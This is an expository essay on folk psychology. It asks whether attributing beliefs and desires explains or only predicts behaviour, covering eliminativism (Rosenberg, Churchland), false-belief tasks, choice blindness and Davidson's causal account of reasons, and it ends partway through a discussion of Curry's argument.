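# Whether attributing beliefs and desires explains behaviour or only predicts it

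## Two questions about attributing beliefs and desires

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of making sense of people through what they believe, want, hope, fear and intend. When Mary walks to the corner shop, a neighbour might think that she wants bread and believes the shop has some. This thought makes sense of what Mary is doing. It also helps the neighbour guess what she will do next, for instance that she will turn back if someone tells her the shelves are empty. Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether attributing this belief to Mary explains why she walks to the shop or only helps other people predict where she will be.

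The neighbour's judgement is an attribution, in which the neighbour is the attributor and Mary is the target. The belief's content is what it is about, in this case that the shop has bread.

This episode raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is how the neighbour gets from Mary's coat and the direction she is walking to a judgement about Mary's mind. She may apply a quick rule (people who head that way with a bag want groceries), or she may work from a model of Mary's mind, asking what Mary has seen, what she would conclude from it and what she would then do. The second question is whether Mary's wish for bread and her belief about the shop are among the causes of her walk.

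The neighbour's correct prediction reveals little about how she reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), in its 2016 revision, describes a man, John, who expects a driver, Betty, to stop at a red light. John may reason that Betty believes it is safest to stop, that she wants to be safe, and that people generally act to get what they want in the light of what they believe. Or he may reach the same prediction by relying on the fact that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people mostly use the second, quicker method in such cases, and that his colleagues have exaggerated how much people reason about minds. That method uses a behaviour rule, which leads from observable cues to an expected action without representing any mental state. Other quick rules do end in an attribution, as when the neighbour sees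 the bag and immediately concludes "she wants bread".

How the neighbour reasons about Mary has no effect on why she acts. Mary may walk to the shop at eight every morning out of habit, whether or not she needs bread. In *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its 2025 revision of the same entry, Peter Carruthers argues that explanation by belief and desire fails for whole classes of action, including habits, fast skilled performances and many things people do out of emotion. If he is right, a neighbour can reason flawlessly about Mary's beliefs and still be wrong about why she left the house.

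The answers to the two questions can therefore combine in any way:

| | The wish and the belief are among the causes of Mary's walk | They are not |
|---|---|---|
| **The neighbour uses a quick rule** | She sees the bag, thinks "bread", and is right | She sees the bag and thinks "bread", but Mary is walking out of habit |
| **The neighbour reasons from a model of Mary's mind** | She recalls that Mary finished her loaf last night and knows the shop bakes daily, works out the rest, and is right | She reasons just as carefully, but Mary is walking out of habit |

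The mistakes in the right-hand column are ordinary ones about one person on one morning. Philosophers consider the more drastic possibility that every attribution belongs in that column because beliefs and desires never cause anyone to act. Paul Churchland proposed in 1981 that folk psychology is a radically false theory. If he is right, this elaborate but mistaken model is shared by the whole species.

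Much confusion comes from the word "heuristic", which writers use in two senses. In one sense, a heuristic is a quick procedure that the attributor uses, which ignores some relevant information and is often right. Someone who sees wet umbrellas in a hallway and concludes that it is raining has used one, and the conclusion is still plainly true or false. In the other sense, a heuristic is a useful device that isn't claimed to be true. A navigator may treat the stars as points on a vast sphere turning around the Earth, even though no such sphere exists and the arithmetic can be slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word mainly in the second sense when it presents Daniel Dennett's account of attribution as a heuristic for "quick and dirty predictions", though "quick" also suggests the first sense. Evidence that people attribute beliefs quickly concerns the attributors' procedure,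 so it has no bearing on whether the beliefs are real.

### Mechanisms and two kinds of cause

A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that most philosophers in the field have settled on roughly this minimal definition, after a decade of competing and more demanding ones. In Mary's case, the mechanism would be something like this: light from an empty bread bin reaches her eyes, she remembers the shop and the way there, some planning process results in a decision to go, and her nerves and muscles carry her down the street. A full description would name the parts and give the order, timing and effect of what each one does.

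Whether any part in that description corresponds to the words "believes that the shop has bread" depends partly on how strictly we define a part. Stuart Glennan, who offered one of the earliest of these definitions in 1996, required that one could in principle remove a part from the mechanism and study it in another setting. A belief that consisted in the state of half the brain would have trouble meeting that requirement. The short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms might also fail to meet it, though nobody wants to exclude them from biology, and the minimal definition drops the requirement.

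"Cause" needs the same care. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), argued that people use the word for two different relations, dependence and production. Mary's belief is a dependence cause of her walk if, without the belief, she would not have gone. James Woodward's version of the idea puts it in terms of an intervention, a change made to one factor alone to see what else changes with it. Suppose someone could alter Mary's belief about the shop and leave everything else about her as it was. If she then stayed at home, the walk depended on the belief. (Calling over the fence that the shop has sold out is only a rough approximation, since the news might also put her in a bad mood.)

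Her belief is a producing cause if it is a working part of the process that generates the walk. This is a stronger claim about what goes on inside her. *Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) describes an inner cause as a cog in a cognitive mechanism.

Hall's examples show that each relation can hold without the other. In the first, Suzy flies a bomber to its target while Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have destroyed her plane. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the fight takes place hundreds of miles away and has no effect on Suzy, so it is hard to see how the shot helped to generate the bombing. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw breaks the bottle, although the bottle would have broken without it.

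Both patterns can arise in Mary's case. Suppose her sister meant to ring at eight and keep her talking until noon, but a power cut disabled the sister's phone. Mary's walk depends on the power cut, although the power cut is not part of what produces it. Or suppose that if Mary hadn't wanted bread, she would have remembered a letter she had to post at the shop. Then her wish for bread produces a trip she would have made anyway.

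Hall admits that intuitions about the bomber vary a good deal, and rests the argument for two concepts on a conflict of principles instead. Production runs through an unbroken chain of events, each next to the last in space and time, but dependence need not, so no single relation can fit both. Philosophers have not agreed on a final analysis of either. Kistler (2025) surveys the main theories in *Metaphysics of Causation* and concludes that none completely reduces causation to something else, but that several mark useful distinctions.

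Dependence is less contentious than production. Curry points out that even philosophers who dismiss inner causes accept that people would often have acted differently if they had believed something different. The exceptions are those who think there are no beliefs, and some who think that explaining an action by a belief is not causal explanation. Most of the dispute is about production, where a prior question is whether the neighbour means to say anything about cogs when she says that Mary believes the shop has bread. Curry argues that no one has offered good evidence that ordinary attributors do. If they do not, finding no such cog in Mary's brain would not show that the neighbour was mistaken.

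### Where the debate came from

Gilbert Ryle set the terms of the modern argument in 1949. He attacked the "paramechanical" idea that attributing a belief means positing a hidden inner cause, and proposed that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel accordingly in many situations. Wilfrid Sellars replied in 1956 with a fable about a community whose members talk only about behaviour, until a man called Jones suggests that inner episodes, modelled on speech, lie behind what people do and help to explain it. In this story, talk of thoughts begins as a theory about things nobody has observed. Donald Davidson's 1963 paper on reasons and causes turned most philosophers against Ryle, and in the early 1970s David Lewis treated the commonplaces everyone accepts about the mind as a theory that fixes what words such as "belief" and "desire" mean. In 1978 two psychologists studied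 the attribution of mental states in the laboratory, with a chimpanzee.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas. After each tape they offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it. Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They conceded that this first experiment could not rule out the simpler explanation that she recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. The experiment addressed only whether Sarah attributed mental states, and they put off asking whether a chimpanzee's attributions would be accurate because they thought that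 was too hard to test for the moment.

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from the same paper, in which Premack and Woodruff say that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and can be used to predict what others will do, but neither reason requires the theory to be true.

The origin of the term "folk psychology" is less clear. Dennett has claimed to have coined it in its current sense in 1981, but Mölder (2016), in *Mind and Folk Psychology*, notes that Churchland used it prominently the same year and had included it in the index of a 1979 book. The similar German term *Völkerpsychologie*, which Moritz Lazarus coined in 1851, had a different subject, the supposed spirit of whole peoples. Mölder also warns that some authors use "folk psychology" to mean the practice of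 attribution and others to mean a theory supposed to underlie it, so they can seem to disagree when they are discussing different things.

### The false-belief task

Sarah's test had a weakness that affects any test in which the target's beliefs are true. If Mary believes the shop has bread, and it does, someone who knows nothing about beliefs can still predict her correctly by expecting people to go where the bread is. To tell whether someone is attributing beliefs or relying only on where the bread is, an experimenter needs a target whose belief is false.

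Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test for children in 1983. A child watches a puppet, Maxi, put chocolate in a cupboard and go out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a second place. When Maxi comes back for it, the experimenter asks the child where he will look. A child who answers based on where the chocolate really is will name the new place, while one who answers based on Maxi's belief will name the cupboard. Experimenters usually add control questions (where is the chocolate now, and where did Maxi put it?) to check that the child has followed the story.

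Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three-to-four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, while 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine did. Forgetting explains little of this, since the middle group had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of their errors. In 85% of cases, the children who answered correctly also expected that Maxi would send a rival to the chocolate's actual location if he wanted to deceive him, and would direct a friend to the empty cupboard.

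Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) later confirmed the trend with age in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, which pooled 178 studies. Children's scores rose from below chance to above it during the preschool years. The youngest children scored below chance because they consistently said Maxi would look where the chocolate really was, rather than guessing. Simplifying the task raised scores but did not remove the trend, which Wellman and colleagues took as a sign that children acquire a new concept and don't just get better at taking the test.

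A child can fail the task for reasons unrelated to beliefs because, as Bloom and German (2000) observed, it also requires following two characters through a story and remembering both hiding places. A child may also pass without understanding beliefs. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* reports research from Arizona State University suggesting that four- and five-year-olds use two rules: whoever has not seen something does not know it, and whoever does not know gets it wrong. With two hiding places, the wrong answer can only be the cupboard. When the researchers added a third, the rules no longer picked out one answer and the children guessed. On that account, children begin to understand belief at six or seven.

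Maxi is a puppet. He has no beliefs, and somebody's hand moves him, yet a child who attributes a belief to him correctly predicts where he will go. An experimenter can learn only about the child from a false-belief task, however well designed it is.

### Three views of what moves the target

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the neighbour will usually be right about where Mary is going. Alex Rosenberg defends the shortcut view, which holds that attributing beliefs and desires is an evolved habit that predicts usefully but misdescribes the causes of behaviour. The inner-cause view, which Jerry Fodor held outright and Davidson with qualifications, is that beliefs and desires are states inside Mary that produce what she does. The pattern view, most closely associated with Dennett, is that the neighbour describes a real regularity in what Mary does and would do, whatever the mechanism behind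 it.

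## The view that attribution is an evolved shortcut with a false account of causes

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, defends the shortcut view at length in his book *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018). His immediate target is narrative history, in which historians explain events by what the people involved believed and wanted. Why did Kaiser Wilhelm promise Austria unconditional support in 1914? Why did Hitler declare war on the United States when he didn't have to? Rosenberg thinks every answer that cites a belief and a desire is wrong, for a reason that applies equally to the neighbour's thought about Mary. (Mary and her bread come from a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.) His argument runs roughly as follows:

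1. The human habit of attributing beliefs and desires grew out of an older ability to track predators and prey, which people share with other mammals and with birds.
2. The habit lasted because it helped early humans predict a few people nearby over the next minutes or hours.
3. Natural selection favours what is useful for survival, whether or not it is true.
4. Neuroscientists have found out how brains store information and use it to guide behaviour, and the states that do this have no content.
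5. So there are no beliefs or desires, which would need content, and every explanation that cites them is false.

In an interview with New Humanist, Rosenberg says that when the rainforest shrank, early humans were left on the African savannah, where they were puny beside the large predators and could survive only by cooperating. They already had the instinct that other animals use to follow what prey and predators are doing. As language developed, he says, this instinct turned into a theory that people act on their desires in light of their beliefs. Rosenberg calls the theory a "quick and dirty solution", good enough for a handful of friends and enemies within sight. In *How History Gets Things Wrong*, a column he wrote for Time about the book, he adds that people apply the theory too widely and see motives everywhere in nature. He also holds that apes lack it, which is hard to reconcile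 with what Premack and Woodruff concluded about Sarah.

The fourth premise rests mainly on research with rats. An experimenter can tell where a rat is from the firing of certain cells in its brain. Rosenberg argues in Duke Science & Society's *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?* that only the experimenter uses the firing as a map, while the rat's cells just pass on pulses that eventually move its legs. He extends this to humans because their brains have the same kinds of cells in much the same arrangement. He therefore told Marshall in an interview that the Kaiser "wasn't thinking about anything at all" when he made his promise. On Rosenberg's view, neural processes drove the Kaiser, who had thoughts only in the sense that he had those processes.

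The first three premises do not establish the conclusion. They explain how people could have come to rely on a false theory, but evolution could have given them a true one in the same way. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which needs the further assumption that beliefs, if they exist, must be brain states with content, so that neuroscientists would have found them in the brain. One reviewer, van Woudenberg (2020), complains in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* that Rosenberg asserts this assumption without arguing for it. Curry's point that ordinary attributors may not be talking about inner mechanisms at all also counts against the assumption.

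### Ptolemy and Watson

Rosenberg often compares folk psychology with Ptolemaic astronomy. In Ptolemy's model, each planet travels on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used this model for more than a thousand years and predicted the positions of the planets well, although epicycles do not exist. Rosenberg ranks folk psychology below Ptolemy's theory because astronomers could predict where a planet would be years ahead, while nobody can predict exactly what a person will do tomorrow.

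The comparison shows that the shortcut view could be correct, but it is weaker evidence that the view is correct, because astronomers gave up epicycles only when they had a better theory of the same planets. Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, accepts this and says that folk psychology had no rival until recently. He thinks neuroscience now provides one and has already replaced folk psychology for laboratory rats, since an experimenter can predict which path a rat will take from its neural activity alone. However, nobody can predict Mary's shopping from her neural activity alone.

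Rosenberg has a separate argument against content. In 2011 IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Viewers could predict many of its correct answers by supposing that it wanted to win and knew a great deal. Yet Rosenberg told Marshall that Watson has no beliefs or desires, because the electrical charges on its microprocessors are about, say, Paris only if somebody interprets them that way. Brains are physical systems too. If they also get their content from an interpreter, that interpreter's brain would need another interpreter, and so on without end. The alternative is that some physical states are about things without an interpreter, which Rosenberg thinks is impossible. He concludes that nothing in Watson or in us has content.

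The regress stops if content can come from something other than interpretation. The number of rings in a tree trunk depends on the tree's age whether or not anybody counts them. This kind of correlation isn't enough for a belief, because a belief can be false and a correlation leaves no room for mistakes. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske therefore added the idea of function. On their accounts, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and it can perform that function badly, as a heart can pump badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists half a dozen attempts to find a natural basis for content. Rosenberg thinks theories like Millikan's and Dretske's failed, but he concedes that they "did come close", which makes it hard to treat the regress as a proof.

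Part of the disagreement is about what it takes for a brain state to have content. Neuroscientists constantly describe brain states as representations. Rosenberg replies that they mean only that the brain uses a correlation, or a structure that matches something outside it, and that beliefs would need more than this. But beliefs may not need everything he asks for. Feser (2009), in *rosenberg responds to his critics*, objected that an earlier version of Rosenberg's argument moves too quickly from the claim that brains don't store sentences to the claim that nothing in them is about anything. A state might point to an object without stating anything about it.

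### Churchland's stagnant theory

Paul Churchland had argued for a similar conclusion much earlier, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), by assessing folk psychology as he would any other old theory. To show that it is a theory, he wrote out some of its laws. According to one, a person who wants something, believes that a certain action would bring it about, and is able to perform that action will do so unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way. He compared such laws with those of physics. A physicist who says that a body has a mass of five kilograms calculates with the number, much as a neighbour who says that Mary believes the shop has bread reasons with the proposition that the shop has bread.

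As a theory, folk psychology can be false, and Churchland thought it did badly on every count. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, differences in intelligence or how someone catches a ball on the run. Its scope has shrunk, since people once explained the wind and the sea by their moods and now apply it mainly to each other, yet they explain behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are also joining into a single account of human beings, in which Churchland could see no place for beliefs and desires. He expected neuroscience to displace folk psychology altogether, a position known as eliminative materialism, or eliminativism. But he wrote that the theory's failures "do not (yet)" prove it false, though they make it a serious candidate for elimination.

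Many philosophers of the time were functionalists and could reply that a belief is whatever inner state plays a certain role in linking perception, other mental states and action. On this view it doesn't matter what the state is made of, so the details of neurons pose little threat to folk psychology. Churchland answered with a story about alchemists, who thought that a spirit, mercury, made metals shiny and easy to melt. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to reflect light, to melt when heated and so on, and that chemists were describing only the underlying material. The same move would rescue almost any bad theory. The story shows that functionalists need an independent reason to think folk psychology picks out the right roles, but not that they lack one.

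The most common reply to Churchland's list of failures is that a theory can be incomplete without being false. People don't expect the neighbour's thought about bread, for example, to explain how Mary catches a ball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Woodward made this reply in 1985 and added that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology.

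Churchland and Rosenberg reach much the same conclusion, but different discoveries would refute them. Churchland predicted that neuroscientists would never find states that behave roughly as people suppose beliefs do, so he would be wrong if they found some. Rosenberg thinks neuroscientists have already settled the matter, and he would be wrong if any of the states that guide behaviour turned out to have content. They also disagree about why attribution works as well as it does. Churchland suspected that people apply folk psychology selectively and force their interpretations to fit. Rosenberg grants that its success with people close by is "literally unrivaled", and credits natural selection for that success.

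Rosenberg and Churchland expect different futures for folk psychology because they disagree about where it comes from. Rosenberg thinks it is nearly innate and compares it to the appendix, which has outlived its use but nobody can wish away. Churchland thought people learn it, and could imagine them learning something else. He speculated about implants that would connect two people's brains as closely as the two halves of one brain, and about libraries of recorded neural activity in place of books.

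### Reasons that did not move anyone

Anyone who denies that beliefs and desires cause behaviour has to account for introspection, which seems to show that they do. Mary can report that she is going out because she wants bread. Churchland answers that introspection is a learned habit of describing one's inner states in the terms of folk psychology, so it can be as misleading as the sight of the stars turning overhead.

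Rosenberg offers an experiment in which people hear the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which sound like noise to most of them at first. Then someone points out that "to dog" can mean "to follow", and the words seem to acquire a meaning (dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs). The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson take this change to be a direct experience of content. Rosenberg thinks only the accompanying mental images have changed. But the listener can now also say which dogs do the following, and new imagery doesn't obviously explain that ability.

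Psychologists have better evidence against introspection. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did what they did. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by picking a cause that sounds plausible.

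Their article became famous, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, found no experimental programme that continued the work, and offered their own method as a remedy. (This is the psychologist Lars Hall, not the philosopher Hall who distinguished two concepts of causation.) Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had introduced the method in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had not chosen.

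Participants noticed about one swap in eight at the time, and at most about a quarter counting suspicions they voiced afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had actually turned down. A British Psychological Society digest reports that these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as those for real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. It is an especially clear case of confabulation, giving a made-up explanation in good faith, because the experimenters know that the stated reasons cannot be the ones behind the choice.

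Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have since found the effect in a variety of settings, but its size varies a good deal. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 participants detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants caught 18.9% of 238 altered identifications immediately and 60.9% at some point. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about a tenth of the swaps immediately and more than half in retrospect, while children choosing toys noticed half or more immediately.

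Low detection rates may also partly reflect politeness. Johansson told the BPS that interviews after the original study ruled out the possibility that people had been afraid to speak up. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured participants' pupils as well as their behaviour, and concluded that many people detect the swap without reporting it. This is a serious qualification, because pupil responses don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk, and someone who notices the swap but plays along is not confabulating.

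Even at its strongest, the effect doesn't support the claim that there are no beliefs and desires. To describe it, the experimenters have to say that a participant preferred one face and then defended the other. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse effect, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action, and this description also assumes that people have wants. In the stockings experiment, position may have affected people's choices by producing a passing judgement that the last pair looked best. These experiments show that people can be badly wrong about which beliefs and desires moved them. This weakens introspection as a defence of folk psychology, but leaves open whether beliefs and desires caused their behaviour.

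Making up reasons may even be useful. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that behaviour comes from several sources, including habit, instinct and social norms, and that some of these can carry valuable information even though they involve no reasoning about how to reach a goal. Suppose a woman avoids a certain street out of habit, after some unpleasant encounters that she no longer remembers. When a friend asks why, she says she thinks the street is dangerous. That thought was not why she avoided the street, but now that she has it, she can warn the friend and plan a safer route home.

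Cushman calls rationalisation a useful fiction because it credits reason with something it didn't do, yet can improve later reasoning. In this account, people also adopt the beliefs and desires they invent. Taya and colleagues describe something similar in choice blindness, where people come to like the rejected option a little more. Rosenberg could welcome the idea that a false attribution is useful. But the idea that people adopt what they invent doesn't help him, because the woman's explanation, though false about her past behaviour, gives her a belief that affects what she does next.

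### What the evolutionary premises add

Rosenberg writes in the book, as quoted by Van Woudenberg, that folk psychology's "Darwinian pedigree is no reason to accept it as true". This is a modest claim, because it gives no reason to reject folk psychology. To undermine folk psychology, Rosenberg needs a debunking argument, one showing that people would believe it whether or not it was true.

One would need to know whether beliefs exist before using the evolution of attribution to cast doubt on them. Human eyesight also evolved because it was useful, and it was useful largely because it was accurate, since an ancestor who misjudged the distance to a branch could fall. Natural selection similarly favoured people who correctly predicted what their companions would do. Whether it also favoured people who were right about the causes depends on what the causes are. If people's behaviour does depend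 on what they believe, someone who kept track of beliefs would have predicted it better than someone who didn't.

Van Woudenberg objects that the premise would also undermine science. If evolved minds aim at survival and not at truth, we have no reason to trust what they conclude about neurons or evolution. An eliminativist can answer that natural selection didn't produce neuroscience, and that scientists test their theories with instruments and throw many of them out. This is a fair answer, but it makes trust in a theory depend on how well it stands up to testing rather than on its origin, and folk psychology also faces tests many times a day.

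Rosenberg still has to explain why a false theory passes so many tests. Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020), in *The End of Histories?*, cite a passage where he says that the theory works well because it treats people as systems that pursue ends by various means. They see a tension between this and his claim that human behaviour has no purposes. He resolves it by arguing that past rewards and punishments have shaped people's neural circuits, so that their behaviour suits their surroundings and looks purposeful. For example, Mary has found bread at the shop before, and her brain now sends her there. This explains, without mentioning beliefs, why her neighbour can predict where she will go. But a defender of folk psychology might say that it describes how Mary came to believe that the shop has bread.

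### Does denying all content defeat itself?

Reviewers also argue that Rosenberg refutes himself. Van Woudenberg compares him to a fully dressed woman who announces that she is naked. The simple version of the objection is that asserting something expresses a belief, so someone who writes a book denying that beliefs exist must have at least one.

Churchland had already answered this objection with a parallel he owed to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people commonly thought that living things differed from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. Anyone who denied this could have been told that, if they were right, they had no vital spirit, so they were dead and their words were meaningless. This reply presupposes the theory in dispute. The charge against eliminativists does the same, because the idea that assertion requires belief is itself part of folk psychology. Taylor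 (1994), in *How not to refute eliminative materialism*, rejects such charges of incoherence outright, and Lycan, who opposes eliminativism, argues against it without using them.

Paul Boghossian published a version of this objection in 1990 that is harder to escape. He took the content of a belief to be the condition under which it would be true, and claimed that the best arguments against content in the brain apply equally to content in sounds and marks on paper. If those arguments succeed, no sentence has a truth condition either, so "there are no beliefs" isn't true and "Mary went out because she wanted bread" isn't false. This is worse for Rosenberg, who concludes that certain explanations are false, than for Churchland, who foresaw a successor to language whose strings nobody would evaluate as true or false.

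Rosenberg concedes that he shouldn't use the words "true" and "false" without justification, but argues that his critics can't use them to refute him either. Philosophers have no agreed theory of truth, and a century of work hasn't solved the liar paradox, the puzzle raised by sentences such as "This sentence is false". To show that language could work without content, he cites models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms of how organisms as simple as microbes could evolve signals that coordinate their behaviour. To say what is wrong with folk psychology, he spells "true" and "false" backwards to make two new terms. Theories are "eurt" if they have whatever property makes the best natural science so good at prediction, and "eslaf" if they have the property that explains why other theories predict weakly and fail to improve. He leaves it to further research to find out what these properties are.

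This avoids the contradiction, but it replaces the claim that the neighbour is wrong about Mary with the much weaker claim that folk psychology is one of the theories that predict poorly and do not improve. That is close to Churchland's argument, and a person could accept it while still thinking that Mary went out because she wanted bread. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey, whose reply to Boghossian the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, reached a similar verdict in the early 1990s. They held that eliminativists still have to supply a new theory of language, and that this makes their view implausible but not incoherent.

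The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that content might belong to public language without being in anyone's brain. A community's norms for using words correctly could be enough to make sentences true or false, and Rosenberg could then call explanations false again. But people who share such a language can also state reasons, criticise them and act on them, so it would no longer follow that Mary had no reason for going out just because her neurons lack content.

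Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth raise a different objection, that if people have no purposes, there are no treaties, wars or congresses. A gathering is a congress only because of what those attending mean to do there. Rosenberg wants to explain the long peace after the Congress of Vienna by the spread of successful strategies among the European powers. They argue that, on his own principles, there was no congress and nothing to explain. They compare the case to the backward loops of the planets, which astronomers stopped treating as real motions after Copernicus. The comparison may help Rosenberg more than they intend, because astronomers still explain why the planets appear to loop. He could likewise try to explain why the movements of certain human bodies in Vienna looked like a congress.

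### Limited range

Rosenberg also argues from folk psychology's limited success. Its predictions get worse as they cover more people, or people more distant in space and time, and he sees no improvement over thousands of years. But he admits, in a passage van Woudenberg quotes, that its predictions about people nearby over the next few minutes and hours are "fairly good".

A theory can be true and still predict only a short way ahead. Weather forecasters rely on well-tested physics, but they cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next month, because small errors in their measurements grow with time. The neighbour knows much less about Mary's mind than forecasters know about the atmosphere, and Mary's beliefs change whenever she looks around. Even if beliefs and desires do cause behaviour, predictions based on them would become less accurate the further ahead they reached, and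 historians with only letters and memoirs to go on would keep disagreeing about the Kaiser. Rosenberg insists to Marshall that his complaint against historians is that they get the causes completely wrong, not that their evidence is thin. To use their disagreements as evidence for this, he must therefore first rule out the simpler explanation that they know too little.

The lack of improvement is a better argument, since forecasters have extended their range over the decades. One could answer that most people attribute beliefs to manage daily life, not to refine a theory. Rosenberg replies that economists have tried to refine it, by turning it into a formal theory of choice and testing it in the laboratory, and that their predictions are no better as a result. He judges all of behavioural economics this way in a footnote. Van Woudenberg also accuses him of a double standard, because he criticises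 historians for their lack of predictive success while praising Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* for its Darwinian explanations, which also concern past events.

Defenders of folk psychology should worry most about cases well within its range, such as Mary's walk out of habit and the shopper who chose the stockings on the right but gave some other reason. Finding out how common such mistakes are takes experiments, and an argument that counts every attribution as a mistake cannot help with that.

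## The view that beliefs and desires are inner causes

On the inner-cause view, the neighbour who says that Mary went out because she wanted bread correctly identifies what caused her to go. The best-known defence of this view starts by distinguishing a reason that someone has from the reason on which she acts. The experiments on stockings and photographs also rely on this distinction.

### Having a reason and acting on it

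Suppose Mary wants bread and also wants to be out when her sister rings. Either desire would make sense of her leaving the house at eight, but she might leave because of only one of them. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that the desire she acts on is the one that causes her to leave. His paper is the first in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

Davidson used the term "primary reason" for a favourable attitude together with a belief. Mary's primary reason for walking to the shop might be that she wants bread and believes that walking there is a way to get it. The attitude can be a moral principle, a lasting taste or a whim. If a man who had felt an urge all his life to drink a can of paint gave in one day, the urge would be part of his reason, even if he never thought it worth doing.

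A primary reason makes an action intelligible from the agent's point of view. But Mary could want bread, believe that going out would get her some, and still go out for some other reason. An account of reasons must therefore explain the difference between "she went out, and she wanted bread" and "she went out because she wanted bread". Davidson thought the difference was that, in the second case, the desire and the belief caused her to go out. He recommended this causal account as the best one "failing a satisfactory alternative", but did not prove that no other account could work.

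Other philosophers believed they could explain actions without mentioning causes. A. I. Melden used the example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we know that he is signalling, we see the movement as part of a familiar practice and understand it. Davidson agreed that reasons let us redescribe actions in this way. But a driver who is approaching a turn, knows he ought to signal and raises his arm might be waving to a friend. Calling the movement a signal explains it only if he raised his arm in order to signal, and this relation between reason and action was what needed explaining. Redescription also doesn't rule out causes, since a doctor who calls an injury a burn is describing it by its cause.

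Critics also objected that beliefs and desires are lasting states, whereas causes are events. Davidson answered that people often cite states as causes, for example when they say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. Some event must also have set off the collapse, just as noticing the empty bread bin might set off Mary's action. Curry points out that Davidson therefore regarded the belief as a condition closely tied to the mental events that produce the action, not as a producing cause itself. This makes his position weaker than Fodor's.

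Another objection was that causes fall under laws, and no law says that people who want bread and believe a shop has some will go there. Davidson accepted that there is no such law. He also thought nobody could refine our rough generalisations about reasons until they predicted actions accurately, because the reason that explains an action afterwards was only one of many considerations beforehand. But he argued that someone who sees a rock hit a window knows why the window broke without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, but it may describe the events in quite different terms. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, nobody would look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events. The laws that cover Mary's walk might likewise be neurological or physical.

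If this is right, Rosenberg cannot infer from folk psychology's weak predictions that it is wrong about the causes of behaviour. Evidence that people misreport their own reasons does not undermine the argument either. Davidson imagined someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare Charles pain and to get him out of the way, and who is mistaken about which motive caused the act. He can be mistaken about this only if one of the motives did cause it.

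Davidson's argument concerns what we commit ourselves to when we explain actions by beliefs and desires, so it cannot show that anybody has them. Paul Churchland thanked Davidson for establishing that commitment, and later used it as a premise in arguing that beliefs do not exist.

### Whether dependence is enough

Curry thinks Davidson did have a satisfactory alternative available. Curry reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that each action has one primary reason, or set of primary reasons, that uniquely explains it. The second is that only an inner cause could give a reason this unique explanatory role.

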